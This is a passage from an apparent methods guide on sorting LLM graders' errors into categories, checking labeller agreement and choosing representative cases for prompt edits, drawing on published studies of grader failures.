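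### Checking the categories with a second person

First drafts of categories are often unreliable. In a pilot by Li, Bahsoon and Chen, kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. They then revised the scheme, and two people labelling failures independently reached a kappa of 0.65 for the type of failure in one set of records and 0.72 in another. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) reports agreement above 0.92 across 60 narrow categories, after the team had written boundary examples for each one and practised together on 50 cases.

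Overall agreement can be high even when one category doesn't work. Suppose the definition of "credit for a keyword" in the invented example still has its draft wording, "passes a wrong answer that uses the right term". A second expert sorts the 36 errors using only the written definitions. The expert agrees with the evaluator on 34 but puts both ignored contradictions under "credit for a keyword", which the draft wording allows. Agreement is 94% and kappa is about 0.92, yet the two people agree on neither contradiction. The extra sentence on boundaries in the definition above would settle both cases.

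Oladri and colleagues found a much larger gap of this kind between human and model labels. They sorted models' answers to reasoning problems into six categories, two for correct answers and four for wrong ones. Two people labelled 300 answers and agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.906. All 21 disagreements were about whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was complete or skipped too much.

Two model judges then labelled 600 other answers and agreed on 71.3%:

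| Category in Oladri and colleagues | Agreement between two model judges | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with sound reasoning | 90.3% | 227 |
| Correct, with incomplete reasoning | 82.2% | 73 |
| Wrong, skips necessary steps | 80.6% | 155 |
| Wrong, accepts a false premise | 38.8% | 85 |
| Wrong, carries an early mistake forward | 0% | 36 |
| Wrong, goes on past the right result | 7.7% | 13 |

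The judges agreed only about 55% of the time across the four kinds of wrong answer. Overall agreement was higher because half of the sample was correct answers, which were easier to classify. The low agreement weakens one of the study's findings, which the researchers call only suggestive. Compressing a small model seemed to cut from 15.8% to 0.2% the share of wrong answers that carried an early mistake forward, but that result depends on one judge's labels for this category, which a second judge never confirmed.

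The printed example for this category may confuse readers too. In it, Sam has 12 marbles and John has three times as many. The study lists the model's total of 48 as wrong, although 12 plus 36 is 48. The study doesn't show whether unclear examples contributed to the judges' disagreement, but a second person would struggle to learn the category from this one.

The study covered reasoning problems, not graders' mistakes, so its percentages won't apply to graders. But an evaluator who wants a model to count errors by category should still compare the model's labels with a person's first, separately for each category.

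### When to stop reading

Qualitative researchers stop at saturation, the point where new cases no longer add categories or change existing ones. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) offer a similar rule of thumb. They recommend collecting about 100 varied traces (complete records of individual user sessions) and continuing for as long as new traces are informative. They also recommend annotating at least 30 by hand before a model suggests any failures, because early suggestions can bias the annotator.

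They wrote these rules for AI products in general, such as customer-support agents, and describe their advice as opinions about what works in most cases. The figure of 100 doesn't transfer directly to a grader's errors because their traces include sessions where nothing went wrong, whereas the 36 invented errors were already filtered from 400 graded answers. The advice to read the first 30 by hand still applies, and here it covers nearly all the errors.

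Researchers sometimes set a stricter rule for when to stop coding failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of hidden flaws in code repairs by AI agents, stopped after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new failure codes. A kind of failure that occurs in 3% of traces has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 traces, so the rule should catch moderately common failures but can miss much rarer ones.

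With 36 errors there is no room for two batches of 50, and a shorter run without surprises depends on the order of reading. The single wrong total might come up third or thirty-fifth. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't depend on order. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next error is of an unseen kind ≈ categories seen exactly once / errors seen

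In the invented example this is 1/36, or about 2.8%. The calculation works because it matches what happens if you set aside each error in turn and look for its category among the other 35. Only the wrong total's category is missing, so one error in 36 would have belonged to a new category.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single case. Without the wrong total, it would have been zero, which is surely too low because even a kind of error that made up 8% of the grader's mistakes would have a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 36. The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the errors. If each of the four rejected methods had its own category, five categories would have one error each, and the estimate would rise to 14%. If the only categories were "too strict" and "too generous", the estimate would be zero, but only because categories that broad could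 hold almost any error.

The estimate applies only when this grader marks similar answers. A new set of questions or an edited prompt can produce kinds of error that did not appear among the original 36.

### Building the taxonomy with a model

One person can read 36 errors, but a grader that marks tens of thousands of answers may produce too many to read. Husain describes a tool in which a person annotates while a model updates the list of categories, searches earlier records for each new pattern and chooses what to show next. The person still has to check the groupings. In an example from hamel.dev, users keep complaining about "lag", and a model files the complaints under "performance issues", so nobody notices that slow responses are a recurring problem.

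*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) automates both kinds of coding. For each failed output, a model gets the task, the reference answer and the output, and describes the single most important problem. The model then goes through these descriptions one by one, adding each to an existing category or creating a new one with a name and a short definition. The result is a list of categories with counts.

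To test the method, the researchers wrote their own descriptions of 297 failures from 12 datasets. The strongest models identified the same problem about two thirds of the time, and the smallest only 31%. Another model judged whether two descriptions matched, and on a sample of 50 it agreed with a person 85–90% of the time.

The grouping was less successful. The researchers compared the model's groups with their own using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data, where each group consisted of one problem reworded many times, but only 0.14 on the real failures. Part of the drop must come from the first step, because the model was grouping its own descriptions and about a third of those were wrong. The model's reports have category names and counts similar to the human ones, but the categories often contain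 different cases. This matters to anyone who plans to pick a case from each category and edit the prompt around it.

Models also tended to find faults in correct outputs. When asked to list every problem in an output, GPT-4o usually listed three, regardless of how many there were. Evaluators should therefore give the model only outputs with confirmed errors and ask for one problem in each.

Even an imperfect report can be useful. In the 2026 version of the paper, Chirkova and colleagues revised a simple system twice using only the generated reports, and its score on a set of date questions rose from 4% to 62%. By far the largest category in the first report was correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for their format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format rather than the reasoning. On a film-recommendation task, where the system already scored 78%, the same procedure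 added two points.

Coarse categories seem easier for models to apply. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) compared a four-model panel's labels for 117 agent traces with expert labels. The categories came from a model, and for broad areas of failure the panel and the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.725. But broad areas are less useful for rewriting a prompt, because that usually requires knowing a specific cause.

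### Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization

Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, go one step further and let a model write the new prompt as well. Their method, ETGPO, works as follows:

1. A model attempts a set of problems five times, and the program collects every failed attempt.
2. A second model reads the failures in batches of six. For each one, it finds the earliest mistake, explains how the mistake led to the wrong answer and assigns a category. From the second batch on, it also sees the existing categories and reuses them where possible.
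3. The program discards every category that occurs in only one problem, ranks the rest by number of failures and keeps the top ten.
4. The second model writes advice for each remaining category, with a wrong and a correct example, and the program adds this advice to the original prompt.

The rule about single problems matters because one unusually hard problem, attempted repeatedly, can produce five failures. These would look like a common category if the program counted only attempts. Likewise, each disputed answer counts as one error for the invented grader, even though the evaluator ran the grader on it twelve times.

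Singh and colleagues tested ETGPO on six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, multi-step questions and logic. ETGPO raised GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy from 66.1% to 69.1%, while GEPA, a rival method that repeatedly rewrites and tests prompts, reached 67.7%. ETGPO used about 2.3 million tokens per benchmark to produce its prompt, compared with GEPA's 6.5 million. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ETGPO raised average accuracy from 74.2% to 77.5%. Another rival, MIPROv2, reached 77.2% but used more than six times as many tokens as ETGPO.

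To measure how much the taxonomy contributed, the researchers replaced it with ten randomly chosen failures and had the second model write advice from those. Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell by 1.4 points. Nearly all of the loss was on the logic benchmark, and the difference in mathematics was within the margin of error. Shortening the advice to a sentence or two per category lowered average accuracy more, by 2.2 points. These comparisons used the same problems that had supplied the errors, so they are weaker evidence than the main results, which came from separate test problems.

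Some of the categories were also very broad. The first one for competition mathematics, "Algebraic or Geometric Calculation Error", covers sign errors, wrong formulas and miscalculated distances, and its advice begins with an instruction to double-check every step. If each category should have one cause, this one should be split into several.

All of these tests involved solving problems, not grading answers, so they don't show that ETGPO would improve a grader. A mathematics problem usually has one answer that anyone can verify, whereas a grader's reference labels depend on human judgment and are sometimes wrong. Ranking by frequency can also discard errors that matter in grading. Applied to the 36 invented errors, ETGPO's rules would keep five categories and drop the one for wrong totals, even though a miscount on a final exam could matter more to a student than its frequency suggests.

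## Errors that recur in published studies of LLM graders

Several research teams have sorted LLM graders' mistakes by cause, in tasks ranging from grading mathematical proofs to judging chatbots' replies to harmful requests. Their categories can serve as a checklist for the second reading of the errors, and help separate mistakes that a better-worded prompt might fix from those that need code, better input or another model.

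### Wrong answers that look right

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges of whether another model had answered a question correctly. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the full solution. A program checked 64,824 verdicts for each judge and setting. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time. Among the top three judges, 60–65% of the errors were false passes. Similarly, 23 of the invented grader's 36 errors are false passes.

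This share understates the leniency if most of the solutions were correct, because there were fewer wrong ones to pass. If 80% were correct, for example, Phi-4 passed about a third of the wrong solutions and failed only about 5% of the correct ones.

Some false passes seem to happen because the grader follows the student's working too closely. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of solutions correctly when it had to answer in one word, but 85.5% when it could reason at length. The extra errors were mostly on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer. However, only the one-word prompt included an instruction to look just at the final answer, which may explain part of the drop.

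A plausible remedy is therefore to edit the prompt so that the grader compares the final answer with the reference before it reads the working. Cutting the reasoning short on every task would be a mistake, because long reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A general instruction to be strict is also risky, because it can make a small model reject correct answers.

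Adding similar models to a panel of judges is unlikely to help. Laddha and colleagues tried every panel of three from their five best judges, and the best panel beat Phi-4 alone by only 0.06 points, because the top judges mostly make the same mistakes.

### Correct work marked down

LLM graders can also be too harsh. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had OpenAI's o3-mini grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a university course. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant independently graded the same answers. The two assistants chose the same rubric level for solution quality 87% of the time, but the model matched the graduate assistant only 67% of the time.

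The researchers describe three causes, without counting the cases of each:

- The model often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did, probably because the line between a "major" and a "minor" error is partly subjective.
- It took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed students to skip.
- It sometimes compared the proof with the instructor's solution and marked it down for taking a different route.

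Laddha and colleagues saw something similar in competition mathematics, where their top judges occasionally failed correct solutions with uncommon notation or derivations.

Since the assistants mostly agreed with each other, they probably shared conventions that the prompt left out. Better criteria could state these conventions by defining "major" and "minor", listing the steps that students may skip and explaining that proofs other than the instructor's can be valid. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend making such conventions explicit but didn't test whether this improves the grades.

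The parts of the question also depended on one another. The model and the graduate assistant agreed on all 30 answers to the first part but on only 10 answers to the last, where the two assistants agreed on 28. The model could see the earlier parts, so missing input probably doesn't explain the disagreement. It may have needed a rule on whether to deduct marks again in later parts for an early mistake. All of these results come from one question and one fairly old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about other courses.

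### Wrong totals and unfamiliar terms

Some errors in older studies are now mainly of historical interest. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked models to write a few sentences on a topic such as sewing while illustrating several named skills, such as metaphor or the red herring. The two graders, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, were unreliable at adding up the points, so the researchers asked for a separate score on each item and added the scores with a short Python script. They also corrected the point for keeping to the sentence limit when a grader got it wrong.

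Current models are much better at arithmetic, but a program still does sums more cheaply and reliably.

Yu and colleagues also found that some models could not recognise a skill even when a text demonstrated it correctly. They chose their two graders after checking samples by hand, and added a definition and an example of each skill to the prompt. They don't report how much the definitions helped. Adding a definition is a sensible first step when a grader misreads a term, but if the model still can't apply the term, it needs to be replaced.

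LLaMA-2-70B-Chat also favoured models from its own family. When the task called for three skills, it credited LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with 70% of the skills and Mistral-7B with 44%, while GPT-4 credited them with 25% and 36%. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded a smaller sample, but it gave the smaller models in its family higher grades throughout the study. The obvious remedy is to use a grader from another family and have people spot-check the grades.

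### Faults in the rubric

A grader can follow its criteria faithfully and still give a bad score, because the criteria are at fault. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, built a taxonomy of such faults from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. It has nine categories:

| Fault | Example, adapted from Aich and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
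| Subjective language | Ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| No means of checking | Ten points for correct totals on 30 invoices, without an answer key |
| Bundled requirements | One ten-point item for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criterion | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and language |
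| Wrong objective | A haiku about winter has to include five academic citations |
| Too rigid | The rubric requires one software library when others would do |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Easy to game | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Wrong weights | Five points for a memo's filename and one for its main recommendation |

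The researchers found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, by playing all five expert roles on a panel. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.5's judgments of importance differed from the rubric writers', and the writers may have been right.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much bundled requirements affect scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. They split each bundled criterion into equal parts and regraded the same replies. For example, if a criterion gives six points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs, the split makes each sign worth two points, and a reply that mentions only one drops from six to two.

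Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations, while splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 19 points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same. Neither version is automatically right, since a physician may require only one of the three signs. Rewriting the criteria is the natural way to fix a faulty rubric, but the experts who set the standard should approve the change.

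Models are not yet dependable at finding these faults. Five models flagged anywhere from 11% to 30% of the medical criteria as bundled, and their average pairwise kappa was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of fault. The same models agreed well on whether a reply met a criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

An error taxonomy can miss faults in the rubric. If the experts used the same faulty rubric to produce the reference labels, they and the grader may agree on a bad score, and the case never appears among the disagreements. Someone has to review the rubric separately.

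### Graders that look for harmful replies

Safety evaluations often use an LLM grader to decide whether a model's reply is harmful. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, tested such a grader at Microsoft on 1,250 pairs of prompts and replies. Human annotators had rated each text from safe to highly harmful in four categories: hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The grading prompt used Microsoft's public definitions and examples of each category.

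With GPT-5 as the grader, 93.4% of the 5,000 ratings of replies were correct. Most replies were safe, so overall accuracy was high even though the grader did poorly on the harmful ones. Only 23% of its harm flags were correct, and it caught just 48% of the actual harm. It did much better on users' prompts, where 82% of its flags were correct and it caught 92% of the harm.

Hu and colleagues analysed 329 grading errors on replies. The grader flagged safe content in 233 cases, missed harmful content in 76, and recognised the harm but misjudged its severity in 20. Two causes accounted for about 91% of the errors. The grader had difficulty with an educational or explanatory framing in 155 cases and overreacted to particular words in 143. For instance, a reply that explains why a slur is offensive may have to mention the slur. Two models assigned these causes and agreed in 81% of cases, and a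 third settled the rest, so the exact split is uncertain.

Criteria that distinguish discussing harm from promoting it are a plausible remedy. Adding one safe and one unsafe reply from the dataset to the prompt as examples did little. The share of flags that were justified stayed at 23%, and the share of harm caught rose from 48% to 52%. But the researchers drew those examples at random, so the result doesn't show whether examples of the two main causes would help.

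Explicit instructions have a mixed record too. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested several harmfulness judges on replies of known types. The judge from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get round models' safeguards, was instructed to treat empty agreement as harmless. Its average harm score for replies that agreed to help but contained nothing useful was still 0.961 out of 1. An instruction to ignore disclaimers seems to have worked better for another judge, StrongREJECT, which scored truly harmful replies above irrelevant ones. For empty agreement, as for the missed paraphrases in the invented example, a worked example may help more than another instruction. The evaluator could also add a separate question about whether the reply contains usable information, or try another model.

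### Opposite errors from two models on one task

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of errors between models. It uses 931 records of AI agents attempting tasks on Android phones, such as creating a folder or finding a parking lot. Two to four people checked each record and settled any disagreement about whether the agent had succeeded.

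For their error analysis, the researchers took five existing judging methods, which differ mainly in what the model sees:

- SPA-Bench's judge gets every screenshot, with the agent's actions marked.
- One version of the A3 judge gets only the last screenshot and a description of the items on it.
- The other version of A3 breaks the task into subgoals and checks each against the screenshots.
- AndroidArena's judge mostly reads a text record of the actions and screen contents.
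- AgentRewardBench's judge gets the last screenshot, a list of items on the screen and a summary of the steps.

They ran all five methods with GPT-5-mini and again with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and kept the cases that at least four methods got wrong. There were 48 for GPT-5-mini and 78 for Qwen, and only 22 were in both sets. The researchers sorted the failures into seven causes. On a sample of 30, two people working from the written definitions agreed on 29.

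| Cause in Wang and colleagues | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *False fails* | | *30* | *7* |
| Relying on the last screen | The agent creates a folder, then moves to another screen | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar form of success | The task is to start a chat, and the judges expect a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Change not visible | The agent queues songs but never opens the queue | 7 | 1 |
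| No visual confirmation | No screen shows that an account became private | 2 | 1 |
| *False passes* | | *18* | *71* |
| Ignored constraint | The agent opens a parking lot, but not the nearest one | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent types a note but doesn't save it | 5 | 27 |
| Lookalike screen | The final screen only resembles the right one | 8 | 17 |

Most of GPT-5-mini's shared failures came from grading too strictly, while Qwen's came overwhelmingly from grading too leniently. A development set built from Qwen's errors would consist largely of ignored constraints and unfinished tasks. Edits based on it would tend to make the prompt stricter, which could make GPT-5-mini's most common errors worse.

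The remedies also differ by cause. A clear statement of what counts as success might fix the chat example. For invisible changes and lookalike screens, the judge needs better evidence, and Wang and colleagues suggest letting it operate the phone to check. More screenshots should help a judge that relies on the last screen. In a simpler judge the team built, going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model. But more input may not be enough, because in each of these cases at least two of the methods that failed already had a record of the earlier steps.

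For ignored constraints and partial completion, a natural edit is to make the judge check each requirement in turn. The subgoal version of A3 does something like this, but it was no more accurate than SPA-Bench's judge. Using Qwen, both were right 80% of the time. Using GPT-5-mini, A3's version was right 78% of the time, compared with 91% for SPA-Bench's, and it recognised only 64% of the successful attempts. A3 and SPA-Bench differ in other ways, so the checklist may not be the whole reason for the gap. A small change in code, counting an attempt as successful when the agent had met 80% of the subgoals instead of all of them, raised A3's accuracy from 78% to 81%.

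Even the strictness of GPT-5-mini depends on the method. The published accuracy figures imply that it made about 65 false passes and 22 false fails with SPA-Bench's judge, but about 32 false passes and 187 false fails with the version of A3 that is given only the last screen. Both methods used the same model on the same 931 records, so changing the prompt and the input was enough to make most errors false fails instead of false passes.

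Graders also differ in whether they favour their own model family. Unlike the LLaMA-2 grader in *Skill-Mix*, Qwen was harsher on failed attempts by an agent from its own family than on other agents' failures, after allowing for how the other judges treated the same agents. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference.

An error taxonomy therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt, input and task. The published categories suggest what to look for, but their frequencies don't carry over. If the evaluator in the invented example switched to another model, it might grade some of the 9 missed paraphrases correctly but make new keyword errors. The evaluator would have to grade the 400 answers again and sort the new errors to find out whether the old counts still held.

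## Choosing one representative case per category

The evaluator in the invented example has sorted 36 grader errors into six categories and now wants to edit the prompt while looking at only six of them. One person can keep six cases in mind, reread the grader's reasoning on each after every edit, and see at once what changed. Whether this also improves the grader depends on five premises:

1. The grader's errors fall into a small number of clusters.
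2. The errors in one category share one cause.
3. A single case can display that cause.
4. An edit that repairs the chosen case also repairs its siblings, the other errors in its category.
5. The edit does little harm to answers the grader already marks correctly.

The last two are predictions about a prompt that nobody has written yet, so only experiments with edited graders can settle them. The others concern errors the grader already makes, so you can check them before editing the prompt.

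Software testers use similar reasoning in partition testing, where they divide a program's possible inputs into groups and try one from each. They assume that the program behaves the same way throughout a group, so one member can stand for the rest. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) calls this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. For the hypothesis to hold for a grader, the errors in a category must all come from the same fault in the old prompt and respond to the same edit.

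### Whether errors cluster

A short list of categories proves little, because any set of errors can be sorted into a few groups if the groups are broad enough. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automatically grouped 961 failures by AI agents. Its usual rule requires the members of a group to resemble one another, on average, more than any of them resembles an outsider, and it produced 505 groups. Without that requirement, chains of pairwise resemblance joined the failures into 23 groups, one of which held 650. Choosing one case per group would not work either way, because 505 cases are too many to study and no single case could represent 650 mixed failures.

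But those failures came from many agents doing anything from legal work to spreadsheets, and one grader applying one prompt to one test has fewer ways to go wrong. *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues, 2026) describes grading errors as "structured clusters", although it sorts them only by the correct score and the score given. In the invented example, the three largest categories hold 29 of the 36 errors, so using representatives saves work, which it wouldn't if most of the errors needed a category each.

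### Whether a category has one cause

Errors that look alike often have different causes. A conventional category for incomplete work covered 264 of the agents' failures, which the automatic method spread across 163 groups. For example, some agents planned an action but never carried it out, while others did the work but stopped before saving the file. Causes are also hard to identify from a record. *AutoEmpirical* (2025) gave models reports of software bugs and a ready-made list of causes, and the best model chose the right cause for only 49% of the bugs. The paper suggests that the reports often lacked the necessary code.

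*ProbeAgent* directly tests suspected causes of failures. A model proposes an explanation for one failure, then builds "sibling tasks" that keep the supposed trigger but change the subject, the data or the file format. The same agent then attempts the siblings. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 94 had results from at least three siblings. The error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings for 20 of the 94, in a smaller share for 26, and in none for 48. About half of these explanations therefore predicted nothing beyond the original failure, though all had seemed plausible enough to test.

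The same test takes little work with a grader, because the evaluator only has to write a few more student answers. For the keyword category in the invented example, these might include "The puddle dried by evaporation, which means the water soaked into the ground" and "Friction slows the sledge because it makes the sledge heavier". Both use the right term but explain it wrongly. If the grader passes most such answers, the keyword is a plausible cause, but if it fails them, the evaluator should reconsider the category.

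The method strictly requires only that the same remedy work for every failure in a category, even if their causes differ. The grader might miss some paraphrases because their wording differs from the reference answer's and others because it treats everyday words as vague, and one worked example might fix both problems. But nobody can know that before trying the edit, and a shared cause is the best reason to expect it.

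### Whether one case can display the cause

Any single answer has many features, and the grader's error could depend on any of them. For example, an editor who had seen only the answer "Metal is a good conductor, so the cold goes into your hand" might add the rule "Fail any answer that says cold moves". That rule would fix this case but not the errors about evaporation or friction.

The evaluator is in a better position, having read all 14 keyword errors and defined the category. The definition determines what the new rule should cover, and the evaluator uses the case only to check whether the grader follows the rule. A rule about cold doesn't fit the definition, so the evaluator can reject it without testing it. This protection disappears if someone gives a model the six cases without the definitions and asks it to fix the prompt.

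Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used several cases to describe each cluster of failures in *ProbeLLM*, a system for finding patterns in language models' mistakes. They showed a model about three failures from the cluster's centre and several from its edge, and paired each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model had answered correctly. They reasoned that even a tight cluster may mix several mechanisms, and that a nearby success helps to show where the failures stop. A single case is therefore a poor basis for discovering a cause, though it can illustrate one that the evaluator already understands.

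### Four selection rules on one category

Suppose that the 14 keyword errors in the invented example take three forms. In 8 of them the student uses the right term with a wrong explanation, in 4 the term stands alone, and in 2 the student says something true that explains nothing. Four selection rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice for the spoon question (invented) | Keyword errors of the same form |
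| --- | --- | --- |
| Most typical case | "Metal is a good conductor, so the cold goes into your hand." | 8 |
| Case nearest the pass-fail boundary | "Metal is a good conductor, so heat flows quickly from the spoon into your hand." | 8 |
| Clearest case | "Because of conduction." | 4 |
| Smallest set that covers every form | One of the first two answers, "Because of conduction." and "Metal is a conductor, which means it lets electricity through." | 14 |

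The most typical case is the one most similar to the other errors in its category. An evaluator can find it by reading when there are 14 errors, but when there are thousands, a program can compute an embedding for each error (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together) and choose the one with the smallest total distance to the others in its category. Embeddings of the question or answer alone mostly capture its topic, so *ProbeLLM* first adds a description of the error to the text. The evaluator's notes could provide that description here. A repair based on a typical case is the most likely to work on the rest of the category, but the case may be so easy that even a loosely worded rule would fix it.

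The case nearest the boundary is the one that needs the smallest change to deserve the opposite verdict. Here, the student only has to reverse the direction of the heat. A rule such as "A term alone earns no credit" doesn't apply to this answer, which contains a full explanation, so the evaluator has to write a more exact rule. Software testing offers some support for choosing this case. According to *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020), one input per group should in principle be enough to catch a fault, but later results suggested that inputs at the edges of groups can reveal more faults than random inputs or arbitrary group members.

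The relevant boundary is the experts', not the grader's. An answer that the grader gets wrong on eleven of twelve runs is closer to the grader's boundary than one it gets wrong every time, and almost any edit to the prompt might lead the grader to get it right.

Experts are more likely to disagree about borderline answers, and the cause of a grading error on them is less certain. The grader might have passed the spoon answer because it misread the direction of the heat, not because of the keyword "conductor". But in this invented example, the grader fails the same answer when that word is removed, so the keyword probably was the cause.

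The clearest case is the least likely to be mislabeled and is a good example to show colleagues, but a crude rule can fix it. The rule "A term alone earns no credit" would correct the grade for "Because of conduction." but might not change the grades for the eight wrong explanations.

Finding the fewest cases that cover every cause, or every form of a cause, is a set cover problem. The evaluator lists what each case displays, and the usual shortcut is to repeatedly pick the case that adds the most items not yet covered. The keyword category needs three cases under this rule, which brings the development set to eight if every other category has a single form. The two extra cases are a small burden. However, the shortcut favours cases with several errors at once, which are awkward to work with.

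The best evidence for boundary cases concerns examples shown to the grader, rather than cases the evaluator uses when editing the prompt. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, searched for the best 4 to 16 graded examples to put in a prompt. They favoured "boundary pairs", answers with similar embeddings but different scores, and each example included an explanation of why it deserved its score and not the next one up or down.

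| Examples in the prompt | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 75% | 58% | 59% |
| Best set found, ignoring boundaries (BRIDGE) | 90% | 76% | 66% |
| Best set found, favouring boundary pairs | 92% | 80% | 71% |

The percentages are accuracy on unseen answers, with GPT-4o-mini, by now an old and weak model, as the grader. BRIDGE, which searches for examples without regard to boundaries, also achieves most of the improvement over random examples. The method that considers boundaries scores 2 to 5 points higher than BRIDGE in every comparison, but on the chemistry tasks 4 points is only about six answers out of roughly 140. The two methods also used different explanations, so the difference may not come from the choice of examples alone.

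The boundary case seems the best default if the experts readily agreed on it, the grader gets it wrong on every run, and it contains only one error. If no boundary case meets these conditions, the typical case is a sensible substitute. This is a judgment from related evidence, since nobody appears to have compared these rules for choosing development cases.

### Unstable cases and cases with two errors

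The six unstable answers stay out of the development set, but their combined results can still show whether an edit helped. If the grader was right on 30 of 72 runs across the six answers before an edit and on 60 of 72 after it, the edit made the grader more reliable on these answers, which no single run could have shown. The development cases need repeated runs too. A case had to be wrong on nearly every run to count as an error, so it should be right on nearly every run to count as repaired.

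A case that triggers two grading errors can hide a successful prompt edit. Suppose a student answers the question that asks for two signs of a chemical reaction with "It fizzed, there were bubbles and it was a chemical change." The grader passes the answer because it counts fizzing and bubbles as two signs. If an edit corrects that error, the grader may still pass the answer by accepting "chemical change" as the second sign, because it is the right sort of term. An evaluator who looked only at the verdict would then discard a good edit.

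To count errors, *ProbeAgent* records each one in a failed run separately. For editing the prompt, another case is a better choice. If the category has no other case, the evaluator can delete "and it was a chemical change", have an expert mark the shortened answer, and check that the grader still grades it incorrectly. The original answer can then be used at the end to test whether the two repairs work together.

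### What six cases cannot measure

A set with one case per category counts rare and common errors equally. Suppose the edited grader gets five of the six cases right, and assume, optimistically, that fixing a case fixes every error in its category. The same score of five out of six could then mean that the edits fixed 35 of the 36 errors, if the remaining failure is the wrong total, or only 22, if it is the keyword case.

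Weighting each case by the size of its category would give 97% and 61%, so the two situations would at least get different scores. But the weighted score still relies on the assumption that the other cases in a category have the same result as their representative, and the six cases provide no evidence of that.

Even repairing six errors drawn at random would be weak evidence of a high repair rate. If an edit repairs a proportion p of all errors, the chance that it repairs all six is p⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.61. Repairing all six therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only repair rates below about 61%. Ruling out rates below 90% would take 29 random errors, all repaired. The six representatives are even weaker evidence, because the evaluator chose them deliberately and keeps editing until all six are repaired.

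A better check is to run the edited grader on the other 30 errors, which takes almost no extra effort. These errors can't replace a test set, but they show whether the edit also fixed the other errors in each category. If it fixes the keyword case but leaves 11 of the 13 other errors in that category unfixed, the rule is too narrow.

Equal weighting does less harm when the set is used only to guide prompt edits. Singh and colleagues discarded error categories seen in only one problem, then varied how many of the remaining categories their prompt gave advice about. On competition mathematics, accuracy was 52.4% with no advice, 52.2% with advice on the three most common categories, and 53.7% with advice on ten. On logic problems, advice on five categories worked as well as advice on ten. These differences are small and were measured on the same problems that supplied the errors, but they give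 some reason to include more than the largest categories.

### Why failures alone are not enough

The development set contains only answers the grader gets wrong, so no edit can lower its score there. On the full 400 answers, however, an edit can break any of the 352 verdicts on which the grader and the experts agreed, and can fix at most 48 errors. Suppose a stricter rule about keywords fixes 10 of the 14 keyword errors but breaks 3% of those 352 verdicts, which adds about 11 errors (0.03 × 352). The grader is now slightly worse, even though its score on the development set has improved.

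The grader has nearly ten agreed verdicts for each of its 36 errors, so even an edit that fixed every error would do net harm if it broke more than about 10% of the agreed verdicts. This threshold is lower for more accurate graders.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate of a model update as the share of previously correct answers that become incorrect. In a neighbouring field, *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested ways to correct the formal logic and planning code that models write. When a language model diagnosed the faults, the repairs broke 11.8% of the correct specifications, which was more than they fixed. When a deterministic program diagnosed them, the repairs broke 1.3%. Graders may behave differently, but at the higher rate the invented grader would make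 about 42 new errors, more than the 36 it started with.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports on a university computer vision exam marked out of 35. A short preamble telling the model to grade strictly pushed 14 of 17 open-weights models to an average error of 8 points or more, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The researchers traced this to two sentences about withholding credit. One was "never give partial credit", which an evaluator could easily write when trying to fix false passes. That sentence alone made two of three models stop grading.

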